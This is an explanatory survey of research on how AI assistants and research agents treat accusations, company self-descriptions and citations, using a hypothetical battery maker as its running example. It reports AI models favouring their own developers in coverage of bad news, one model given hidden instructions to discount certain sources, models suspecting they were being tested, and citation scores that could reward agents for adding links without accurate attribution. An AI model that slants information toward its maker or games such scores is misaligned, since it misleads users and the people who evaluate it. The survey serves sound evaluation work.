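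Gemma could recognize malice when the text gave a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explaining the employee's conduct in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on whom the employee told. Gemma mentioned such a wish in 0% to 1% of its answers. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to between 55% and 93%.

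This suggests that a research agent's assessment may depend heavily on whether the source mentions the accuser's interest. If a news story says that the engineer accusing Quillmar had just lost a promotion, a model will probably take that into account. If the story leaves that out, a model may be less likely than a person to consider a possible motive or search for one. The same might apply when a rival company complains to a regulator.

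However, neither study shows that models are too quick to believe accusations. The scenario states the fraud as fact, so the models never had to judge whether the accusation was true. An accuser can also be both spiteful and right. Because the physician is fictional and has no real motives, the human ratings are a comparison, not a correct answer. The results also don't imply that models are generous to companies. Gemma gave the physician who stayed silent lower ratings than people did on every motive, including the good ones, so it doesn't rate everyone favorably.

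### Whether models go easy on the company that made them

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether language models play down bad news about their own developers. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

Finke and Casper collected stories about AI companies from two years of the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where technology workers share links. A Google model scored each story for relevance, controversy and risk to the company's reputation, and grouped stories about the same event. This gave 193 stories. They added 17 that experts in AI policy and journalism suggested, and 15 about DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies with few stories in the set. They dropped 19 because they could not get the full text, which left 206.

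Three models from each of seven companies then answered 25 prompts about the stories. Some prompts were neutral, such as a request for a summary. Others asked whether the story was accurate, whether its author was biased against the company, or whether the user should boycott the company. Other models scored each answer without being told which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on whether its language favoured the company, whether its content did, and whether it left out damaging information. The average was the answer's favourability score.

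A model can score high without favouring its own company, because some models are more favourable about everyone and some stories are less serious. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for the model, story, prompt and judge when estimating *partiality*, which is how much more favourable a company's models were when the story was about that company. A partiality of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means the best possible score for every story about the model's own company and the worst possible score for every other story.

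| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. If their models were impartial, results like these would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta and Google, and the intervals suggest that any effect is smaller than OpenAI's.

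The effects are modest. By the definition above, xAI's partiality is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale and OpenAI's is about 0.14. No reader would notice OpenAI's in a single conversation, but it could matter across millions of answers biased in the same direction.

One answer that Finke and Casper print shows why partiality is hard to detect. A news article reported OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and the prompt asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's V4 Pro said no, calling the allegation "an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor". The model correctly identified the claim as an allegation and the accuser as an interested party. Its answer is partial only if it is less careful about allegations against other companies. The scoring can't separate caution from favouritism in a single answer either. When the prompt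 asks whether a story is really accurate, a model that doubts the story is scored as favouring the company, even if the doubt is justified. Partiality is a better measure than the raw score because it compares how different companies' models treat the same stories.

Finke and Casper considered several other explanations. A model might doubt a story because the event happened after its training ended, but adjusting for training dates hardly changed the results. The judges might have favoured their own companies, but a separate test found no sign of this. The models might also have behaved differently because they recognized a test. Two Claude models sometimes wrote that the user might be testing whether they would accept fabricated documents. Anthropic's models seemed to suspect fabrication in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. For all four companies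 whose models showed partiality, the newest model scored lowest, though mostly within the margin of error. This could mean the problem is shrinking or newer models are better at spotting tests.

The experiment doesn't show why the partiality exists. A developer might have trained it in deliberately, or it might be a side effect, for example of training on employees' own writing about the company. A model might also come to protect its developer's reputation without anyone having trained it to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that when one model was convinced it was another, its preference followed the assigned identity. If partiality works the same way, it may depend partly on the instructions that tell a chatbot who made it. But that study tested preferences in word associations and in choices such as those between job candidates, and did not look at bad news.

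At least one case of explicit instructions is known. VentureBeat reported that a user had posted screenshots of Grok 3's hidden instructions, which told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. According to Finke and Casper, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged the change to the instructions. The incident was in February 2025 and involved a model they didn't test, so it doesn't explain their result for xAI.

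Searches of the web and the news found no public response to the study from any of the companies. The companies had promised impartiality in earlier policies. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users, and OpenAI's policy forbids steering users by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Both are self-interested claims, and the study is evidence that the models fell somewhat short of them. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them and that the user should take this into account, which no other model did.

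The models in this study received one article at a time and did no searching. A research agent also chooses its sources, which could increase the partiality or correct it. The results combine all 25 prompts, most of which asked for an opinion, so partiality in a plain summary of a lawsuit could be larger or smaller.

### When discounting goes too far

Quillmar's battery might really be the safest on sale. Wu and colleagues point out that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal works when some sources are reliable and others deceptive. Under their equations, if Quillmar cared nothing for its customers (λ = 0), it would praise a good pack and a bad one equally often, so its praise would leave the buyer's belief at its starting point of 50%. Even in this worst case, a reader who thinks "they would say that" has a reason to ignore the praise, but not to conclude that the pack is bad.

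Some self-interested claims deserve a lot of weight. Suppose that selling a bad pack would cost Quillmar as much in refunds and lawsuits as selling a good one earns. Its reward for selling a bad pack would fall from 1 to −1. With λ back at 0.2, it would praise a good pack 88% of the time and a bad one only 12%. Its praise would raise the buyer's belief to 88%, higher than the neutral tester's did. This extends the equations beyond their use by Wu and colleagues, who treat the speaker's and the listener's rewards as independent. It also assumes that Quillmar expects its customers to find out if a pack is bad. A specific claim that others can check, such as a published test result or a ten-year guarantee, therefore deserves more credit than "the safest on sale".

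Experimenters can miss excessive doubt if they count only how often a model falls for a false claim, because a model that believed nothing would score perfectly. Robinson and colleagues' measure therefore subtracts a point for ignoring good advice. Claude Sonnet 4 benefited from good advice in only slightly more than half of the cases they could measure, although it may have accepted some advice and failed to carry it out. In the February 2026 experiment, only players with malicious advisers received the warning, so the results don't show how much good advice a warned player would have rejected.

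An agent can discount a claim and still report it. Quillmar's denial that it hid test results is weak evidence that it didn't, because the company would probably deny it either way. A report should still include the denial, as a newspaper would.

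## Audits of AI answers about news and litigation

An audit tests a finished product on the kind of questions its users ask. The product has to find its own sources, so an audit also catches errors caused by reading the wrong page. One of the largest audits of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, carried out with the BBC.

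Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. All asked the same 30 questions, taken from real audience searches, and some added questions about national stories. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 3,062 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of several criteria. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

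Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

| Share of answers with | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| A significant lack of context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
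| A significant failure to separate opinion from fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Any failure to separate opinion from fact | 21% | 27% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing issue. Of the other three assistants' answers, 18% had one. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having such an issue even if everything in it was true, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. Yet the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. The release makes a stronger claim than the report it is based on, as many university press releases did in the British studies of health news.

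### Opinions and party claims stated as fact

The journalists assessed whether answers made clear what was opinion and what was fact, the criterion closest to the distinction between allegations and findings. They found significant issues on this criterion in 176 answers and lesser ones in another 474.

When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that the United States was "imposing tariffs equivalent to those applied by its trading partners". Radio-Canada's journalist objected that this was the White House's own explanation, which several economists had disputed. Copilot also told Czech Radio, as fact, that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", though its source was an interview with a politician.

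AI assistants repeated organizations' descriptions of themselves in the same way. When the German broadcaster DW asked what the chipmaker Nvidia is famous for, Gemini took half its sources from Nvidia and called the company's graphics cards the "leading choice for gamers". Copilot told Radio-Canada that the 2026 World Cup would be a "historic event for global football", using only material from FIFA, football's governing body. The EBU report discusses both answers under sourcing, so its figures on separating opinion from fact may leave out some self-interested claims.

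Hedges and attributions did not always make answers accurate. One of the shared questions was "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" Critics accused Musk of giving one at a rally in January 2025, and he has dismissed the accusation. Gemini's answer to Radio France was that, according to Radio France, he "allegedly" did. The claim came from a satirical programme, and the answer linked to a British newspaper's video that did not contain the information. Perplexity's search of the website of Georgia's public broadcaster found nothing about the salute, and its answer was that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given one. An agent making the same mistake could search for a ruling against Quillmar, find none and report that a court had cleared the company.

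Assistants also attributed interviewees' views to the broadcasters that had interviewed them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, and Copilot attributed a climate researcher's conclusion to the German broadcaster ZDF. The same error could make an accusation sound independently confirmed. For example, "According to the BBC, Quillmar hid tests" would attribute the claim to a news organization with no stake in the case instead of the regulator suing the company.

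The 6% figure doesn't measure how often assistants state accusations as fact, because many of the answers contained no accusation. The questions included how many countries were hosting the World Cup and who the pope was. An allegation is also a claim about what happened, not strictly an opinion, so a journalist who read "Quillmar hid tests showing a fire risk" might have marked it under accuracy, sourcing or context instead. The rate could be much higher for questions that involve disputed claims. Excluding sourcing issues, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for the World Cup question.

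### A list of failures without legal status

A companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), sorts the errors into 38 types and illustrates them with answers from the study. None of the types concerns the legal status of an accusation, but several resemble the six errors in the Quillmar example.

| Error | Closest type in the toolkit | Example from the study |
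|---|---|---|
| Attribution lost | Failure to signpost opinion | Copilot stated the White House's account of its tariffs as fact. |
| Status raised | Key claims without a source | Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin, although a CBC journalist said that only rumours and speculation about his family are public. |
| Status out of date | Out-of-date information | ChatGPT named Francis as pope in May 2025, after his death. |
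| Accusation invented | Fabricated quotes | Gemini put "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" in quotation marks as a description of Orbán, but the cited source did not contain it. |
| Accusation pinned on the wrong party | Incorrect attribution of opinion | Gemini named SVT as one of Orbán's critics. |
| Self-description stated as fact | Inappropriate use of partisan sources | Gemini repeated marketing language about Nvidia's graphics cards. |

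The toolkit's categories match raised status least closely. A sentence that presented the regulator's allegation against Quillmar as a finding might well have a source. The toolkit would then classify it only as unfaithful to that source, as it would any other distortion.

Yezza and colleagues do include a type for breaches of legal or journalistic standards, and its definition mentions libel. Their only example is an answer that named a child in a Norwegian court case, whose name most of the country's news outlets had withheld. They also have a type for answers that don't make clear who is asserting what. In their example, Perplexity explained why Ukraine can't join NATO by combining claims from opposing sides of the war without saying which side made which. A report that did this with Quillmar might state that the company hid tests and that its battery is the safest on sale, without attributing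 the first claim to the regulator and the second to the company.

Another type of error is a misleading description of a speaker. Perplexity attributed a quote about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. Readers might want to consider that connection before deciding how far to believe the speaker.

One of the few errors about a criminal case concerned Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison in England for a murder before the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in May 2025. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after he was exonerated. According to the BBC story it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The wrong order suggests that the police waited for the court's ruling before looking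 for another suspect, which the BBC's journalist called materially unfair to the police.

### Confident answers to open questions

The EBU report has a chapter on over-confidence but gives no rate for it. The closest figure is the refusal rate, which fell from 3% in an earlier BBC study to 0.5% (17 of 3,113 questions). Fewer refusals aren't a fault in themselves, but some questions have no settled answer. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had responded to one such question with explanation when it should have written "we don't know". The report cites OpenAI research suggesting that models guess because their training and tests reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

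When an accusation is undecided, a confident yes or no would be wrong. A good answer to "Did Quillmar hide its test results?" would be that a regulator alleged it, Quillmar denied it, and the two sides settled before any court decided. That answer states each event with certainty but leaves open whether the accusation is true.

An assistant can also name the source of a claim but leave out how uncertain the claim is. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. According to Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the agency had estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". The attribution is correct, but readers would not learn the probability.

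Readers are unlikely to catch such errors for themselves. Some of the journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

### The BBC's earlier round

The EBU study expanded one that the BBC published in February 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that the BBC put 100 questions to the same four assistants in December 2024, and its journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Research Live reports in *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* that some answers presented the views of people quoted in the news as fact. For example, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited the BBC when they called proposed limits on assisted dying "strict".

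Gemini made the opposite mistake about Lucy Letby, an English nurse, by treating an adjudicated finding as a matter of personal opinion. It wrote that each individual must decide "whether they believe Lucy Letby is innocent or guilty". By then juries had convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others, and the Court of Appeal had refused her permission to appeal. In February 2025 her lawyers asked the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, to review the case. People argue about whether the convictions are sound, but nobody disputes that the juries reached them.

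To see whether the assistants had improved, the EBU compared 362 answers from the first round with 237 that the BBC collected in the second. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell proportionally more, from 12% (about 43 answers) to 3% (about seven).

A change that large is unlikely to be chance, but improvements in the assistants may not explain all of it. The BBC's second-round questions were different, and fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, because the organizers had to choose the shared questions well in advance. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. The 3% also applies only to the BBC. The rate across all the broadcasters was 6%, with a range of 1% to 17%.

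### Raters with a stake in the result

That range may reflect real differences between languages or stricter rating by some journalists. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions in each language, so chance also plays a part. The EBU gave all the broadcasters the same definitions and examples, and project teams checked the evidence for every issue a journalist had marked as significant. These checks would remove unfair criticisms but would not find errors the journalists had missed.

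All the raters worked for organizations with an interest in the outcome. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work and more prominent links to it, and they were pressing regulators to act. When the report came out, CBC/Radio-Canada and several other Canadian media organizations were suing OpenAI for alleged copyright infringement. The BBC's Peter Archer told Borchardt (2025) that his team had expected some inaccuracy in the first round, though perhaps not as much as it found.

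But the EBU published much of its evidence, including dozens of quoted answers that anyone can judge and full tables of ratings, which deserve more trust than the headline of its press release. It also reported the improvement since the first round, which weakens its case for regulation.

The study's method may have caused some of the errors found. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a source incorrectly or in a way nobody could check, often by writing a phrase like "according to" and the broadcaster's name without linking to its work. The EBU thinks the request may have prompted this. People who don't make that request might get fewer false attributions.

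The study also did not have its journalists rate news articles by the same criteria, so it is unknown whether 6% is better or worse than a newspaper's rate. British reporters who worked from press releases in 2006 also stated some parties' claims as fact.

### Forty answers about the TikTok case

The EBU's questions rarely involved court documents. For a much smaller study, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos collected 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States: 145 legal documents, 150 news articles and five academic papers. TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had challenged a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control of it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. It accepted the government's judgment that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, without finding that China had done so. The same claim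 about TikTok could therefore appear in these documents as a politician's opinion, a government argument or a risk that the Court took seriously, and a careful summary would distinguish between these.

In July and August 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. They gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time, though ChatGPT could accept no more than 100. The five questions ranged from one about the main arguments for a ban to one asking for a point-by-point account with page numbers. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

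Twelve answers, or 30%, contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools seldom invented names or figures. More often they made unsupported claims about a document's purpose or readers, or dropped an attribution, which Hagar and colleagues call "attribution drift". For example, one tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok. Some sentences kept a hedge but omitted the speaker, using phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who held the view.

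In one question, the tools had to compare the Supreme Court's ruling with a Washington Post article that had previewed the case eight days earlier. This comes close to testing whether a tool can distinguish arguments from a decision. ChatGPT and Gemini both made unsupported statements in their answers, no matter how many documents they had. The paper doesn't report whether any of those statements confused an argument with the ruling, or give a separate count for attribution drift.

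The paper reports an error rate of 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, but its counts conflict. The methods section lists 10 answers from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, while the results section reports errors in six of 15 ChatGPT answers and four of 10 Gemini answers. Both fractions equal 40%, so the rates still hold if the results section simply swapped the names. Other figures suggest that it did. The paper says that five "alarming" errors made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors. It also reports an average of 4 errors per faulty answer for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. With those averages, the total is 36 if Gemini had six faulty answers and ChatGPT four, and 31 if the counts were the other way round.

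Even with the counts corrected, the rates are rough. A 95% confidence interval around the overall 30% runs from about 18% to 45%, and NotebookLM's advantage could be due to chance. Deciding whether a sentence goes beyond its source takes judgment, but no second person checked the ratings. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional. The study is good evidence that these products sometimes dropped attributions when summarizing material about a lawsuit, but it can't establish how often.

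### Audits from 2026

Companies have since replaced the models behind most of these results. The EBU had hoped to repeat its study regularly, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other groups have tested newer products, mostly for factual accuracy.

Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories from the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The four best chose the right answer from five options more than 90% of the time. Scores fell when they had to answer in their own words. Over 70% of errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong page or missed the relevant one. When it had the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer.

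These results can't be compared directly with the EBU's 45%, because a chatbot could score full marks without saying who made a claim. For example, the answer to one question was a number of detainees that a spokesman had given, and the chatbot only had to pick the number.

When questions in the same study contained a subtle falsehood, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the falsehood 64% of the time. People who half remember a news story often ask such questions. For example, a user might ask "Why did the court rule that Quillmar hid its tests?" when no court has made that ruling. A chatbot that accepted the premise would present the user's mistake as a court finding.

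Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from summaries that Google placed above its search results in March and April 2026. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. Summaries that cited more credible websites were not noticeably more faithful to their sources, so an assistant that reads only court records and respected newspapers could still misreport them.

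Some ways of scoring accuracy give no credit for marking a claim as disputed. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts defined standards for judging AI answers about political news. For factual accuracy, raters mark a claim "false" only if clear evidence contradicts it, and otherwise "true", even when people legitimately disagree. This avoids penalizing an assistant for taking a defensible position. But no court has decided whether Quillmar hid its tests, and without clear evidence either way, raters would have to mark both "Quillmar hid its tests" and "Quillmar did not hide its tests" as true.

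## Citation audits of research agents, and what a citation score leaves out

A research agent's report can contain hundreds of claims, and no answer key covers them. Most auditors therefore check whether the page an agent cites supports the sentence that cites it, not whether the sentence is true. The standard measure is *citation recall*, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) defines as the fraction of claims supported by their cited sources. Another measure, *citation precision*, is based on whether each citation helps support the claim it accompanies. Both scores depend on what the auditor accepts as support, and that choice matters a great deal when the claim is an accusation and the source is the accuser.

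### Two tests of support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, wrote a careful definition of support. They call a sentence *attributable to identified sources* if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where *s* is the sentence and *P* is the passage the system points to. (By "attribution" they mean using sources accurately to support a text, not telling the reader who makes a claim.)

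In their example, the passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes because a reader can work out his age from the dates. If the system had written only "he was 25 years old", the reader would first fill in the missing details from the conversation. The definition also fixes when the reader interprets the sentence, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true on some dates and false on others.

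Suppose an agent writes "Quillmar misled buyers" and cites the regulator's complaint. A checker asks whether "According to the complaint, Quillmar misled buyers" is true, decides that it is, and passes the sentence. But the checker added the attribution, and readers of the report will see the sentence without it.

Under a stricter test, *entailment*, a source supports a sentence only if the sentence must be true whenever the source is accurate. A news story that says "the regulator alleges that Quillmar misled buyers" can be accurate even if Quillmar misled nobody, so it doesn't entail the agent's sentence. The complaint itself is harder to judge because lawyers often write accusations as flat statements. A checker who finds the words "Quillmar misled buyers" on page 12 may conclude that the source matches the report exactly. The agent's sentence fails the test only if the checker treats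 the complaint as a record of what the regulator alleges.

| Sentence in the report | Cited source | "According to" test | Entailment, if the checker considers who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator alleges that Quillmar misled buyers. | Complaint | Pass | Pass |
| Quillmar misled buyers. | Complaint | Pass | Fail |
| A court found that Quillmar misled buyers. | Complaint | Fail | Fail |
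| Quillmar makes the safest home battery on sale. | Press release | Pass | Fail |

The "according to" test therefore catches an agent that raises a claim's status by naming a court that never ruled, but not one that does so by dropping the accuser. It can also catch some outdated claims. "Quillmar owes a homeowner $6 million", written in 2026, is a claim about 2026, and a news story from May 2024 can't support it. "In May 2024 a jury awarded a homeowner $6 million" passes both tests, although it doesn't tell the reader that an appeals court overturned the verdict.

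Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality and the truth of the claim out of their definition, and expected other measures to cover them. A sentence that passes is faithful to its source in their sense, but a high score is not evidence that the report is reliable.

### What the scoring tools accept

Auditors now mostly use language models to check citations, so the test depends on how the instructions are worded. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, gave a model a sentence and the full text of a page, and told it to rate the page's support for the sentence as "full", "partial" or "none". The audit then recorded each result as a yes or a no, but the paper doesn't explain how "partial" was counted. "Partial" would be a reasonable answer when a news story says "the regulator alleges" and the report leaves those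 words out, so that choice could decide whether lost attribution counts as an error.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) pass a sentence if its facts are "supported or consistent" with the page, and fail it if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain. An accusation is consistent with the complaint it comes from, though a cautious model might still call it uncertain.

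*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project on training research agents, has looser instructions. It counts a citation as relevant if the page supports "some key points" of the sentence. "A court found that Quillmar misled buyers" could pass with a link to the complaint, which contains the point about misleading buyers. Any sentence that needs a citation and lacks one gets a recall score of zero. "The regulator alleges that Quillmar misled buyers" would therefore score zero without a link, while "Quillmar misled buyers" would probably pass with one. Training an agent on these scores alone would reward it for adding links but not for naming the accuser.

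Both audit teams compared their model's judgments with people's. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate, on 100 pairs of sentences and sources. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their checker after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. Neither team reports how its checker handled allegations.

### DeepTRACE's eight measures

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues based *DeepTRACE* on an earlier study in which experts from several fields used AI search tools and described what went wrong. They put 303 questions to nine products and settings: 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 research questions from the experts. The table shows the range for five research agents, from OpenAI, You.com, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google, as of August 2025.

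| Measure | What it counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that don't include points on both sides | 54.7–94.8% |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers in the most confident tone | 0–19.6% |
| Relevant statements | Sentences that help answer the question | 12.4–87.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0–66.3% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant sentences that no listed source supports | 12.5–97.5% |
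| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the answer | 5.5–87.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the sentence | 50.3–79.1% |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting sources that the agent cites where they apply | 9.1–87.5% |

None of the eight measures distinguishes an allegation from a finding, or a company's claim from independent evidence. A hypothetical two-sentence report might say "Quillmar misled buyers", citing the complaint, and "Quillmar makes the safest home battery on sale", citing the press release. If the checker counts each document as support for the sentence that cites it, both citations are accurate, every statement is supported, and both sources are necessary. The report would get a perfect score on all five measures of sources and citations, even though it states an accusation and an advertising slogan as fact.

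The measure of one-sidedness comes closest to testing whether an agent distinguishes allegations, findings and self-interested claims. It would penalize an answer to a debate question about Quillmar that gave the regulator's allegations but omitted the company's denial. But an answer that stated both the allegations and the denial as facts would count as balanced, and one that accurately reported an undisputed court ruling might count as one-sided.

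The experts in the earlier study complained that they didn't trust the sources the tools used, which led to a recommendation to give importance to expert sources. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues matched this recommendation to citation thoroughness, which measures how completely an agent cites its supporting sources, but not whether those sources are expert or what they stand to gain.

Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's agent averaged about six citations per answer, and 58% of its citations were accurate, which implies three or four correct citations per answer. Yet the sources supported only 2.5% of its roughly seven relevant sentences per answer, or fewer than one. Other audits support the broad finding that agents often cite pages that don't back their claims, but the exact percentages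 are less reliable.

### Working links, unsupported claims and longer searches

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models on questions from a pool of 130. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who finds that a cited page is about the right lawsuit has therefore learned little about whether it supports the sentence.

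They then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop is 42 percentage points, which appears in the paper's abstract as "42%". The links and topics stayed almost as good as before.

This is a problem for reports about litigation, because an agent may need many searches to learn that an appeals court overturned a verdict. The extra reading could correct one sentence while making others less faithful to their sources. Part of the drop may also come from how the software assigns citations to sentences. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may have based on something else.

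*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces citation errors through three open research systems, each made of several cooperating agents. The agents that summarized a single document made few mistakes, while most of the others made many. Both claims and citations became corrupted as one agent passed compressed material to the next. Changes based on this diagnosis raised citation recall by five percentage points.

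Neither study has a separate measure for legal status or for a source's interest in the claim.

### What experts miss

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object to relying on citations at all. They argue that anyone who checks only citations mistakes support from one text for support from the wider evidence, and that the cited text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They set out instead to check claims against all the available evidence, beginning with human experts.

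The experts were doctoral students with publications in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote research questions in their own specialty, and three research agents produced reports on them. The experts then checked a sample of sentences, with time to look things up. The researchers had hidden 143 sentences with known answers in the sample, including 120 they had altered to make them false. The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly.

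The experts did worse than someone who rejected all 143 sentences without reading them, who would have scored 84%. They got about 56 wrong, and since only 23 of the sentences were true, at least 33 of their mistakes must have been false sentences that they accepted. They didn't know how many errors the researchers had planted, and a plausible sentence with a citation evidently looked sound to them.

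Some of the planted errors resemble mistakes about lawsuits. In one, the researchers swapped two papers, so each got credit for the other's finding. In another, they deleted the caveats about motivation and age from a result about language learners. An expert who misses these errors might also miss a sentence that names the wrong accuser or drops "alleges". However, *DeepFact* covers science and engineering and includes no legal reports.

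The experts became more accurate when they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and reasons, then decided whether to change their original answers. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. The researchers' own checker, which searches widely and reads whole documents, scored 83.4% on its own with GPT-4.1 and cost $1.16 per sentence. At that price, checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. A cheaper version that checks ten sentences together scored 76.3% and cost 21 cents per sentence.

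*DeepFact* has no label for allegations, but its definition of "supported" handles them better than a citation check does. The evidence must guarantee the sentence as written, and no equally credible source may contradict it. "Quillmar misled buyers" should fail, because a complaint proves only that the regulator made the accusation. A checker that looks beyond the cited page could also find the appeals court's ruling. The definition does not specify how to compare the credibility of a regulator with that of the company it is suing.

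One error the experts found involved a self-interested source. A report stated that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills, and cited a press release from ViiV Healthcare, which makes the drug. The expert rejected the sentence because the release included neither the trial nor the figure, and the trial was still running. When explaining the rejection, the expert didn't mention ViiV's interest in the answer. If the release had included the figure, the sentence would have passed an ordinary citation check.

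### Investment reports and company websites

An agent that researches a company will naturally find the company's own pages, as Gemini did when DW asked it about Nvidia. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) audited reports that consist almost entirely of claims about companies. The researchers work at JPMorganChase, which employs analysts to write such reports and so has a stake in how well AI writes them.

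The researchers chose 25 large US companies in technology, finance and health care, and collected 100 professional research reports on them from two firms. They then had agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write reports on the same companies for the same quarters, following each firm's format. A model extracted the claims from each AI report and compared them with the cited pages.

| Agent | Claims the source supports (Firm A format) | Claims the source supports (Firm B format) | Citations to "high-trust" websites (A / B) |
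|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 83.0% | 88% / 83% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 81.0% | 75% / 77% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61% / 59% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 40.6% | 55% / 65% |

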